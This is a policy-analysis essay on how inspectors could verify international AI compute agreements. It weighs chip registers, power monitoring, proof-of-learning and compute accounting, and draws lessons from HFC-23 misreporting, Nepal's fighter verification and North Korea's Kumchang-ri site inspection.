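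Much of the rest has no known address. The regional estimates for 2023 add up to only 43 per cent of global emissions. The monitoring network cannot measure India, Russia or other parts of China, because it has no suitable stations there, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Nor is under-reporting only a Chinese habit. North-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes in 2023, though its latest reports came to 20. Such amounts hardly affect the total, but they are a reminder that a wrong report need not be a lie. (Australia reported more than the measurements found.)

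The reported Chinese cuts were also partly real. Montzka and colleagues point out that in 2023 the world emitted about half as much HFC-23 as it would have if every refrigerant plant had released all its waste. Factories must therefore have been destroying a lot of it, but much less than the reported amount.

By this time the limits had become treaty obligations under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires countries to destroy the by-product "to the extent practicable" from 2020 or whenever they ratified it. The Montreal Protocol Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) found that countries reported releasing 1,003 tonnes from refrigerant and related production in 2024. Other known sources might add 500 to 2,500 tonnes, but about 14,000 tonnes entered the atmosphere. The panel cannot explain the difference of around 10,000 tonnes.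 It has found no significant new source since 2015, questions whether the countries' data are complete, and could not confirm that all countries estimate their emissions in the same way.

The treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026. They encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

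### Why did the reports get worse?

Under the CDM, a factory earned nothing for a tonne of gas unless it could prove it had burned it, so it had good reason to keep records and let auditors in. Under the limits, it faced no penalty for gas it vented unnoticed, and others had to prove that it had vented any. This shift in the burden of proof probably explains much of the change. It would apply to AI chips too, because a state will show inspectors a chip it wants payment for but not one it wants to keep.

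The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive, because the checks changed too, from audits of individual projects to national reporting. Strict audits might have kept the reports honest under a limit as well. The CDM had also excluded new plants, so the factories that vented gas after 2015 may never have received a credit. Nobody has shown that any particular factory first exaggerated for the credits and later hid its emissions.

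### An army that grew before the count

In a smaller case, in Nepal, Maoist rebels may have gained by overstating their strength while the government worried about what they were hiding. A peace agreement in November 2006 ended a ten-year war between the two sides. The Maoist fighters moved into camps, where the state supported them, and locked up their weapons under UN monitoring. A larger rebel force meant more allowances and a stronger claim to places in the national army. Hidden weapons would have let the rebels return to war if they chose.

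The UN mission registered 32,250 people as fighters and then invited them to interviews. It rejected anyone who had joined after 25 May 2006 or was under 18 on that date. By the mission's figures, 8,640 people never came to an interview, 4,008 failed and 19,602 passed. The Maoists had handed in about 3,500 weapons, or roughly one for every six fighters who passed. That could mean that many of the fighters were not really soldiers, that many of the weapons were somewhere else, or that the Maoists were short of guns, as guerrilla armies often are.

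In May 2009 Nepali television broadcast a video of the Maoist leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, known as Prachanda, speaking to his fighters in one of the camps in January 2008. The BBC and other news organisations reported him saying that the Maoist army had really numbered 7,000 to 8,000, and that by claiming 35,000 the party had got about 20,000 approved. His party said the remarks were taken out of context. He spoke a few months before an election and may have been boasting to his troops about how cleverly he had negotiated. The UN mission stood by its verification, which had used criteria that both sides accepted.

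If Prachanda was telling the truth, the checks removed thousands of false claims and still approved more than twice as many fighters as the Maoist army had. Everyone who passed was a real person, present in the camp and apparently old enough. The interviewers could test an age or a joining date, but they had little independent evidence of who had fought. The inflated first claim also helped the Maoists, since they could lose 12,648 people from the list and still have more fighters approved than they really had.

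### What carries over to AI

A state that bought chips to surrender them, as in the earlier example, would be doing the equivalent of what some refrigerant factories did. Extra chips cost far more than extra waste gas, but the state could rent them out while it waited, just as the factories sold their refrigerant. The CDM also suggests that little warning is needed, since a baseline that stayed open for about a year after the programme became public was enough to give factories the opportunity. Negotiations over an AI agreement would probably last longer than that.

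Measuring from a past date would prevent this, but it would be expensive when programmes grow quickly. In the CDM, the price was so generous that factories accepted ceilings below their expected growth. An AI programme may grow several times over in three years, so a state paid on its old total would give up much more than it was paid for. The payer would have to offer a higher rate, which would again reward any state that can get newer chips counted.

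Hiding chips would be more tempting than hiding the gas was. By Öko-Institut's figure, factories with working incinerators could destroy the missing 10,000 tonnes for less than €15 million a year. The reports were wrong even though making them true would have cost so little. In the earlier invented example, hiding just 1,000 chips was worth $20 million to the state.

AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of the atmosphere to measure. HFC-23 released anywhere mixes into the same air and stays there for centuries, so scientists can estimate total emissions from five stations without entering a factory or asking any government's permission. A training run in an undeclared building leaves no global record for outsiders to sample years later. Its electricity use and heat are local and end when the computers are switched off. Chip sales records might provide a rough world total, but they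 would not show which country held any missing chips. Most of the missing HFC-23 has not been traced to a country either, despite more than a decade of excellent measurements.

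## What can inspectors prove about an AI programme?

Inspectors of an AI programme cannot detect hidden chips by sampling the air, so they have to rely on what the state shows them and what they find themselves. A state can prove that it has at least 1,000 chips by letting inspectors run a program on them, but no demonstration could prove that it has no others.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, just as the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Showing that it lacks a capability takes a lot of evidence of different kinds. Exaggeration is therefore much easier to expose than concealment. A state that claims to have 100,000 chips has to show them to inspectors, but inspectors can confirm that it has no others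 only by searching everywhere that chips could be.

Suppose a fifth of the chips on a state's register do not exist. If inspectors pick 30 entries at random and ask to see the chips, the chance that all 30 are real is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800, so a short visit will almost certainly expose the exaggeration. Now suppose the state has hidden chips in 20 of its million commercial buildings. Thirty random visits would have a 0.06 per cent chance of finding any of them, and inspectors would need about 34,000 visits for an even chance. The draft treaty allows twenty challenge inspections a year. Inspectors would follow tips and satellite images instead of choosing buildings at random, but if they found nothing, the strength of that evidence would depend on how reliable those leads were.

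Harack and colleagues describe ways to make the problem more manageable. Inspectors can start with the specific claims in declarations and look separately for omissions. Where the total amount of a resource is known, such as computing capacity, they can also trace as much of it as possible to declared work, which leaves less that could be used for anything else.

### Four questions about a state's chips

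Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took the nuclear inspectors' distinction between correct and complete declarations and adapted it to computing. They arrived at four questions:

- Did the declared work take place as the state describes it? (correctness)
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other large-scale work? (completeness)
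- Does the state have large clusters that it has not declared? (completeness)

An inspection is about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will do it where inspectors are least likely to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for undeclared clusters will be the first check to fail as violations require less compute. Inspectors can monitor a known chip equally well in a large or small cluster, but small clusters are harder to find.

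For some agreements, inspectors need only one of these answers. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement caps the number of chips a state owns, inspectors only have to search for undeclared clusters, because what the chips compute doesn't matter. If a rule obliges a state to carry out certain work, inspectors only have to check that the work took place.

The four questions don't cover whether every declared chip exists, presumably because a chip that doesn't exist can't be used to break a rule. Anyone paying per chip would have to add that question, though it is the easiest one to answer.

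| Method | Misstatement it tests | What it assumes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Invented chips and missing ones, when compared with sales records | The records cover old chips and resales | Feasible for new chips; large gaps for old ones |
| Site visits | Invented chips, and extra chips at declared sites | Inspectors can enter and can recognise a working chip | Could start now |
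| Satellite images and electricity records | Undeclared data centres, and claims about buildings that should exist | The site is big enough to stand out | Works for large sites |
| Network monitoring | False accounts of declared work, and undeclared work on declared chips | The monitors see all the traffic and both sides trust them | Needs research and new equipment |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Declared work that did not happen as described | The state supplies its code and data, and the results are repeatable | Experimental, with known weaknesses |
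| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of these | Enough people know the truth and some will tell it | Could start now; reliability unknown |

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a state may not need to house it in one conspicuous building. But the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

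Later, chips might report their own locations. A server at a known place would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would put the chip within about 150 kilometres of the server. This could replace some visits, but it needs chips that are harder to tamper with, and it would not locate unregistered chips.

Existing records have large gaps that a register would need to fill. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres in its database, which covers only large sites, house 15 per cent of the total. Researchers could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. It would be difficult to hide these in ten data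 centres of 100,000 chips each, but it might not be in a thousand data centres of 1,000. Many of them may belong to ordinary businesses that have never published how many chips they own.

Physical searches work best at the large end of this range. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which software examined satellite images for data centres. It recognised every one that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. The sample included only a few of those, so the test shows that the software can miss small data centres but doesn't establish the size below which it becomes unreliable.

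Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to investigate. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, but so do many ordinary businesses. The paper does not rule out that a state actively concealing its facilities could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although it describes the upper end as difficult to hide.

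### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they still need to know what it computes. They could monitor its connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamp and a hash for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data changes. Inspectors could store the hashes without reading the traffic, and the state would later have to show that its declared work matched them. Inspectors would need other methods to find undeclared clusters.

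Monitors inside the data centre would capture more but would be harder to build. Baker and colleagues estimate that the traffic from one server could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to sample it or analyse it as it passed. Monitoring the links between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the industry. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such traffic that a cluster did only its declared work.

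In principle, the chips could keep the records themselves. Some already have security features that can confirm which program is running and keep its data confidential. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the available features did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current features would withstand a determined government. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

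External electrical sensors let inspectors monitor a chip without having to trust it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then gave a computer model recordings of permitted activity only, when the chip was idle or running a finished AI model, so that it could learn to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training.

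This result is encouraging, but the scale was very small. The AI model that Kimpson trained had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in a 100,000-chip data centre triggered false alarms that often, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour.

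The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was later idle. That mistake is obvious, but other faults in the recording can make the monitor miss training without warning, so Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on work that inspectors know is training.

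### Proving that work took place, and that no other work did

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced a way for an AI developer to prove that it trained a model. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and records which data it used. An inspector can then choose a few stretches of the record, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and compare the results. The inspector has to accept a close match, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so the results will rarely be identical.

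The method was attractive because checking a few stretches takes far less computation than training the model again. Its security rested on experiments suggesting that a false record would take as much computation to produce as honest training. Other researchers soon found a counter-example. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that the weakness was worse than those researchers had realised. They argue that nobody can design a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as a task for future research. Baker and colleagues propose extra checks that would make false records harder to produce, but they are unsure which would be enough.

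Even a perfect proof-of-learning would show only that a particular training run took place. A valid record could support DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3, for example, but would reveal nothing about the company's other chips.

Inspectors using compute accounting have to prove that a data centre did no undeclared work. They work out how many hours of chip time it had, confirm the declared jobs and estimate how many hours those jobs needed. The hours left over are the most that undeclared work could have used.

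A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, about 1.1 million remain unexplained. These may be due to repairs, failed jobs or errors in the estimates, but they would also be enough for nearly four training runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out even one such run. Baker and colleagues designed their approach for much larger violations, in which thousands of chips run for months, and accounting for 95 per cent might be good enough to detect those.

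Such accuracy would be hard to achieve because chips seldom work at full speed. They may reach less than 1 per cent or as much as 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineers' skill. If inspectors underestimate that skill, they will overestimate the hours that the declared jobs needed, and the state could use the extra hours for hidden work. If they overestimate it, an honest state will be unable to account for all the hours its chips ran.

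Compute accounting also fails if the declared jobs are false. A state can hide other work by claiming that its declared jobs used more computation than they did, so that the total still adds up. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check how much computation each declared job needed, as well as whether its results are genuine. The weaknesses in proof-of-learning matter here too, because they affect the evidence for the computation that inspectors would subtract from the total.

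### Asking the people who work there

Staff can expose either kind of misstatement, because an engineer may know that a declared project exists only on paper or that a real one is missing from the list. Large AI projects involve many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

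Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

These methods need no new technology, and several countries already use them in other fields. The difficulty is interpreting a lack of reports. If hundreds of employees report nothing, that is reassuring about the projects they work on, but much less so about projects they have never heard of. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, which may need fewer members as AI does more of the engineering.

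A lack of evidence is more informative when a state is suspected of exaggerating its AI programme than when it is suspected of hiding one. If a state claims to have a team of 500 frontier researchers and nobody can find any of them, the claim is very doubtful.

### A real warhead or a dummy?

Inspectors in a disarmament agreement are concerned with the weapons a state keeps, but they also have to check for exaggeration, because a state can overstate what it gives up in order to hide what it keeps. This problem arises in authenticating nuclear warheads. Suppose a state with 1,000 warheads agrees to dismantle 300. If it hands over 200 real warheads and 100 convincing dummies, inspectors will count 300 and the state will keep 800 instead of 700.

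Inspectors can't open a supposed warhead and look inside, because warhead designs are secret. Researchers have developed two main ways around this. One, the attribute approach, tests for properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium of the right composition. But an object could have these properties without being a warhead.

The template approach compares the object's radiation with a measurement from a warhead known to be genuine, so inspectors first need one genuine warhead. They might choose it at random from missiles on active duty, which are unlikely to carry dummies. In both approaches, the instrument would ideally reveal only whether the object had passed.

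Kimpson's recording of permitted work is also a kind of template and has the same weakness, since a comparison with it is only as reliable as the recording itself.

AI chips should be much easier to authenticate than warheads. Nvidia sells the H100, so inspectors can buy one, run the same test program on it and on a surrendered chip, and see whether the surrendered chip performs as well. This would catch broken chips that a state might hand over for payment. Chips that a state designs and makes for itself would be harder to authenticate, since inspectors might have no independent example for comparison.

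Inspectors could test a finished AI model, confirm that it was the one named in the agreement and watch the state delete it, but they could not tell from this whether other copies existed. Destroying hardware, like destroying a warhead, at least removes the item destroyed, so a payer should be much more willing to pay for destroyed hardware than for deleted software.

### Plans, talent and resolve

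Baker and colleagues' four questions all concern existing chips or work that a state says it has done. A state that wants to be paid more would do better to exaggerate something else, such as its researchers' skill, the size of its future programme or its determination to go ahead.

Inspectors can partly verify a programme's talent. They can meet the researchers, read their publications and test whether they know what their jobs require. But 500 qualified people still might not be able to build a frontier model, and the only convincing proof would be to build one, which a restraint bargain would probably forbid.

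Baker and colleagues consider talent and algorithms harder to account for than chips, because both take up less space and talent has many other uses. Harack and colleagues argue that a state can give a credible account of what a known team does, but can hardly prove that no other team is doing a particular kind of work. So a payer shown an unimpressive team could not safely assume that it had seen everyone.

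Plans are even harder to prove. A state can show inspectors documents, but these prove only that somebody wrote them. The usual way to expose an exaggeration is to ask the state to show what it claims to have. This test fails when the claim is a plan for 500,000 chips by 2029 and the state has been paid to abandon it. If the deal works, the state won't have the chips in 2029, whether the plan was real or a bluff.

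The payer could ask for something that exists today, such as a non-refundable deposit on the chips. In the earlier example, the state gained $700 million by adding 350,000 chips to its plan. A 10 per cent deposit on those chips would cost it about $1.1 billion, so the bluff would lose money. But an honest state that cancelled a real order for 50,000 chips would also lose its deposit, about $156 million, and receive only $100 million for cancelling. It would refuse the deal unless the payer covered the deposit, and if the payer covered every state's deposit, bluffing would be cheap again.

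Inspectors have even less to examine when they assess resolve, because it concerns what a government would do if the payer refused. The money a state has already spent is some evidence, as are its officials' private views, if an intelligence service can learn them. But officials may disagree, and their leader may not have decided. Harack and colleagues mention that inspection can expose a state that is bluffing about its power. Inspection is most likely to do this when the bluff concerns something the state should already have, such as the chips listed on its register.

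## Does a search for hidden work expose exaggeration or reward it?

A search for hidden work can do either. Inspectors looking for hidden chips also see what is missing from the sites they visit, so they catch some false claims. But if they have no right to enter a suspicious building, the state can demand payment for opening it, and it then profits from looking more dangerous than it is. Something like this happened in 1999, when North Korea bargained for months over payment before admitting American inspectors to a suspected nuclear site, where they found empty tunnels.

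### How a search can expose exaggeration

Hidden chips need power and cooling, so a good place to put them is a data centre that already has both. Inspectors looking for them therefore have reason to walk through every hall of the declared sites. In the earlier example of the padded register, a search for extra chips would have revealed that 15,000 of the registered chips were missing.

A search can expose exaggeration only where the state has claimed to have something. The draft treaty's challenge inspections go to unregistered sites, so finding an empty warehouse there doesn't contradict any claim. Empty space is ambiguous even at declared sites, because a company may finish a hall before its chips arrive. An empty hall can disprove a claim about this year's chips but not about next year's.

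A thorough search could also limit exaggeration, because inspectors with good production records would know how many AI chips exist. If one state added 100,000 imaginary chips to its register and all the others were honest, the declarations would add up to 100,000 more chips than the factories had made. Inspectors would know that somebody was lying, though not who. But if another state had hidden 100,000 real chips, the total would look right. Finding the hidden chips would therefore also expose the imaginary ones. This limit applies only to chips, since nobody can keep an inventory of plans or engineering talent.

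The prospect of inspection might also stop a state from exaggerating in the first place, but only if getting caught would leave it worse off than telling the truth. Suppose the payer offers $15,000 per chip and a state invents 10,000 chips, with an even chance that inspectors won't discover the lie. The state gains $150 million if the lie succeeds and loses nothing if inspectors catch it and merely correct the register. The lie is therefore worth $75 million on average, and better inspection lowers that figure without making it negative. A state with other secrets has more to lose, because inspectors who find 10,000 chips missing will probably look harder at everything else.

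### How it can reward exaggeration

Proposals for checking AI agreements mostly concern states that declare too little, as do the four questions from Baker and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves penalties to others, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets aside enforcement and benefit sharing. Neither therefore covers what should happen to a state that declares too much and is paid for it.

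If the rules punish only omissions, even honest officials will over-declare. Suppose a ministry can't tell from its records whether 1,000 old chips still exist. With the fine in the earlier chip example, leaving out a chip that exists costs the state $10,000 on average. Listing one that doesn't exist costs nothing and may bring in $15,000, so the ministry will list all 1,000.

Declaring imaginary chips weakens an agreement that requires a proportional cut, because the state can count them towards the reduction. Suppose a state with 100,000 chips declares 120,000 and promises to reduce its stock by a fifth, to 96,000. It can write off the 20,000 imaginary chips and disable only 4,000 real ones, whereas it would have had to disable 20,000 if it had declared its stock accurately. If the agreement sets a fixed limit instead, imaginary chips do no harm beyond the money paid for them, because nobody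 can train a model on them.

Inspectors who are looking for hidden chips may not check whether the declared ones work. A dead chip wouldn't concern them, so they might only record its serial number. Foreign observers of Soviet military parades could similarly count the missiles but not test them. An Associated Press story in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 November, 1998* (1998) relays a Russian magazine's claim that many of these missiles were dummies. One, which appeared in Red Square in May 1965, came from a project the Soviet Union had already abandoned. According to the magazine, it prompted the United States to build an anti-missile system costing billions of dollars.

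With AI chips, this weakness is easy to fix. Inspectors could run the test program described earlier on 300 randomly chosen chips. That would normally be enough to estimate the share of dead chips to within a few percentage points. Inspectors would need instructions to do this, but no new technology.

A harder problem is that a state can sell access to a suspicious site. Suppose the payer suspects that a building contains a secret data centre, has no right to enter, and would pay up to $300 million to find out. If the data centre is real, the state may refuse any price the payer can offer, because access would expose it. If the building is empty, the state has little to lose by opening it and would accept much less than $300 million. Most of the buildings that states agree to open for a fee will therefore be empty. The payer can then stop worrying about those buildings, but it has also shown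 other states that they can make money by looking suspicious.

A state can sell access to a suspected building only if it is free to refuse inspectors, so an agreement that already gives them the right to enter would prevent the sale. The payer must also take the suspicion seriously enough to pay, and the price would presumably fall if the state repeatedly sold access to empty buildings.

If inspectors find a building empty, the payer still can't rule out hidden chips elsewhere, because no search can prove that a state has none. The state could therefore hint that the inspectors went to the wrong place. But if the agreement bans undeclared clusters, that hint comes close to confessing a violation. The state would do better to say nothing and let sceptics on the payer's side argue that the chips are elsewhere.

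### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea was to receive two modern nuclear reactors for freezing its plutonium programme and, until the reactors were ready, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The deal nearly collapsed four years later over a hole in a mountain at Kumchang-ri, in the north-west of the country.

American suspicions about Geumchang-ri began with satellite photographs from 1989 that showed pipelines and tunnels, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a page by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks. They grew when analysts concluded that the military construction crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, was also working at the site. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and dams and a pipeline could have supplied cooling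 water.

The *New York Times* reported the suspicions on 17 August 1998. Two weeks later, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan, and the claims about the site became more alarming. In October a South Korean opposition politician predicted that the plants there would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year, according to *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists. In November an unnamed American official told a newspaper there was "no doubt" that the site was for nuclear weapons. The official reasoned that nobody seemed to be building a power grid nearby, so whatever went into the tunnels would have to generate its own electricity, which ruled out a food store, a munitions factory and a missile base.

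However, a White House (1998) briefing the same month described suspicions about the site's purpose but no conclusive evidence. Quinones (1998), a former State Department official who had made thirteen trips to North Korea, had already offered a more ordinary explanation in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. Quinones pointed out that the country had put many factories and most military installations underground because it remembered American bombing in the Korean War. In this view, the alarm came from American intelligence officials who leaked to the press because they wanted a tougher policy. Quinones recommended a visit to settle the matter.

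The American envoy Charles Kartman asked for an inspection in Pyongyang in November, and North Korea demanded $300 million in return, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Sanctions or not, North Korea holds the cards*. The United States refused. By mid-December North Korea had reportedly dropped the demand and would accept food and other economic benefits instead, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 December, 1998* (1998). But on 11 January it asked publicly for the $300 million for the first time.

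The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 12 January, 1999* (1999) gives North Korea's reasoning. An official argued that the site was so sensitive that it would become useless for its original purpose once Americans had seen it. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, called the offer "a pretty expensive peek".

The United States and North Korea reached an agreement on 16 March 1999, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reproduces the text. North Korea would provide "satisfactory access" in May and allow further visits. In the next line, the United States agreed "to take a step to improve political and economic relations". That step was an agricultural project to help North Korea grow potatoes. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that inspectors would have access to the entire site on each visit, and that the United States had not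 agreed to pay compensation.

### What did Washington pay?

Two days later, a North Korean spokesman said that the Americans had agreed to pay an "inspection fee", according to a press digest by the Nautilus Institute (1999). The State Department denied this and maintained throughout that food aid was humanitarian. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reported in December that American officials speaking on background had clearly connected the aid to the visit.

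The timing also suggests a connection. In April, the parties signed the agreement for the potato project, which came with 100,000 tons of American food. On 17 May, the day before the inspectors arrived in North Korea, Albright announced another 400,000 tons. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, later described more than 500,000 tons in 1999 as a "quid pro quo" for access. NTI counts 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the amount North Korea had first demanded.

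That coincidence probably overstates the price. The United States had given North Korea 500,000 tons of food in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. If it would have given the same amount again without the dispute, access cost it only another 100,000 tons, or about $50 million at NTI's valuation. If it would have given nothing, access cost the full $300 million. The estimate therefore depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, as does the value of the credits for destroying HFC-23. The 1998 figure is a doubtful baseline because the Congressional Research Service found that Washington was already using food to bring North Korea to security talks.

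Washington's account had some truth in it. GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a study by Congress's auditors, cites a CIA estimate that famine and disease had killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans between 1994 and 1998. American officials told the auditors that the potato project and its food were humanitarian and reflected modest progress in relations. They also said North Korea saw the project and food partly as something given in return for the inspection. The food could easily have been both humanitarian aid and a concession for the inspection.

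The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999) reports that administration officials and their critics agreed beforehand that inspectors would probably find nothing. Washington still gave something in return for access, apparently because Congress had threatened to stop funding the Agreed Framework. The visit helped the administration meet Congress's conditions for $35 million in support for the fuel oil deliveries. What Washington gave therefore depended less on what it expected to find than on how badly it needed to show sceptics that somebody had inspected the site.

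### What the inspectors found

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) gives the State Department's account. A team of fourteen, including technical experts, reached Kumchang-ri on 20 May. After a tour with the local official in charge, they spent two days underground, crossing the complex repeatedly at their own pace to avoid missing anything. They measured and filmed every underground area. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment in them. Above ground, they visited dams, workshops and an electric substation. The substation may have been new, but it shows that the earlier reasoning about the missing power grid was fragile.

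Technical experts then studied the measurements and concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially one like Yongbyon's, and not well designed for extracting plutonium. North Korea could still adapt them with substantial modifications, according to FAS.

Some sceptics thought North Korea had removed equipment before the visit, because satellites had recorded more vehicles and people at the site. State Department spokesman James Rubin replied that construction had not reached the stage at which such equipment would arrive. He added that nobody could pull the wool over American eyes "when there wasn't any wool", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to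 North Korean Facility* (2000).

### Was it a bluff?

Some people suspected that North Korea had staged the whole affair. At a conference in January 1999, the American analyst Leon Sigal suggested that Pyongyang "may be deliberately alarming us" to make Washington negotiate seriously, but he was speaking about North Korea's behaviour in general, months before anyone had seen inside the tunnels. After the visit, Kim Myong Chol, a writer in Japan who sympathised with Pyongyang, mocked the Americans in *Response to Haksoon Paik's Essay* (Kim, 1999) for paying a huge "admission fee". He claimed that North Koreans privately hoped American satellites would find another tourist attraction every year. The essay is a taunt and doesn't show that North Korea planned the affair.

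The evidence for a deliberate bluff is weak. Work at the site had begun by 1989, five years before there was an Agreed Framework to exploit, and North Korea denied from the start that the tunnels had anything to do with nuclear weapons. It also had thousands of other caves and could not choose which one American analysts would notice. North Korean officials did change their story, from a food store to a site vital to national security, but they could have been trying to raise the price or simply been unwilling to discuss their bunkers with Americans. North Korea may also have once planned something there and dropped it. An American official concluded this in December 1998, when North Korea agreed in principle to a visit.

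But a state can profit from a suspicion it didn't create. North Korea could have been surprised by the American interest and still have seen what it was worth. Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, worried that other countries would start charging the United States to check that they were keeping their agreements.

### Testing the arguments against the case

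The Kumchang-ri inspection supports the argument that access reveals empty sites. In three days, inspectors settled a question that satellite images had not resolved in nine months. But the inflated claims they disproved came from American officials and a South Korean politician, while North Korea's denial turned out to be right. If North Korea had boasted of a reactor there, the inspectors would have exposed the boast just as quickly.

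The inspectors never made a full inventory, so the case doesn't support the idea that one limits what a state can claim. A senior American official said at the time that the agreement covered no other site. The case also doesn't suggest that expecting inspectors makes a state less willing to look threatening. The Agreed Framework banned new graphite reactors, so an empty tunnel broke no rule and Washington had no grounds for a penalty. This fits the complaint about one-sided rules, although North Korea can't have over-declared at Kumchang-ri because it hadn't declared anything there.

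The case is equally weak evidence on whether inspectors neglect to test declared equipment, because none was declared. Besides looking for hidden equipment, the American team measured the tunnels, so it could show that they were badly suited to a reactor. This made future threats about the site less convincing. If the inspectors had reported only that the tunnels were empty, North Korea could have hinted the next year that it was about to fill them.

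The evidence best supports the argument about selling access. The United States had no right to enter, since the State Department described the visit as exceptional and at North Korea's invitation. North Korea named a price, both sides argued over the form of payment, and Washington provided food but denied that it was a fee. One American official reasoned as a buyer of access should, and took North Korea's willingness to open the site as a sign that "there probably isn't anything there".

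Finding the tunnels empty also did not settle whether North Korea had a secret weapons programme, as a senior Republican aide in Congress had predicted before the visit. It did have one, the uranium programme that came to light in 2002. North Korea never had to hint that the real work was somewhere else, because its American critics were suggesting it themselves.

### Rules that would work against both

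An AI agreement could adopt several rules that make exaggeration less profitable, though some of them affect concealment too.

| Rule | Effect on exaggeration | Effect on concealment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric penalties: fines for declared chips that don't exist as well as for undeclared chips that do | Falls if the fine is high enough | May rise slightly, as officials leave out doubtful chips | Punishes some honest mistakes |
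| Testing declared assets | Exposes broken chips that a state passes off as working | Catches working chips that a state has hidden and replaced with broken ones | Takes inspectors' time and interrupts the chips' normal work |
| Free access: no payment for any visit | Removes the profit from looking suspicious | Falls, because inspectors can follow more leads | States may ask for more to sign, and rivals may use visits to spy |
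| Payment after the count | Removes payment for chips that inspectors can't find | States have reason to show the chips they want to sell, but may keep some back in case the payer defaults | The state has to trust the payer, or a third party has to hold the money |

The fines for inventing chips and for hiding them don't have to be equal. If the payer offers *p* for each chip and inspectors have a chance *q* of catching an invented one, the state stops gaining from inventing chips once the fine reaches *p*(1 − *q*)/*q*. At $15,000 per chip and a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $15,000. If inspectors caught nine invented chips in ten, less than $1,700 would be enough. Hidden chips are much harder to find, so the fine for hiding them has to be much larger.

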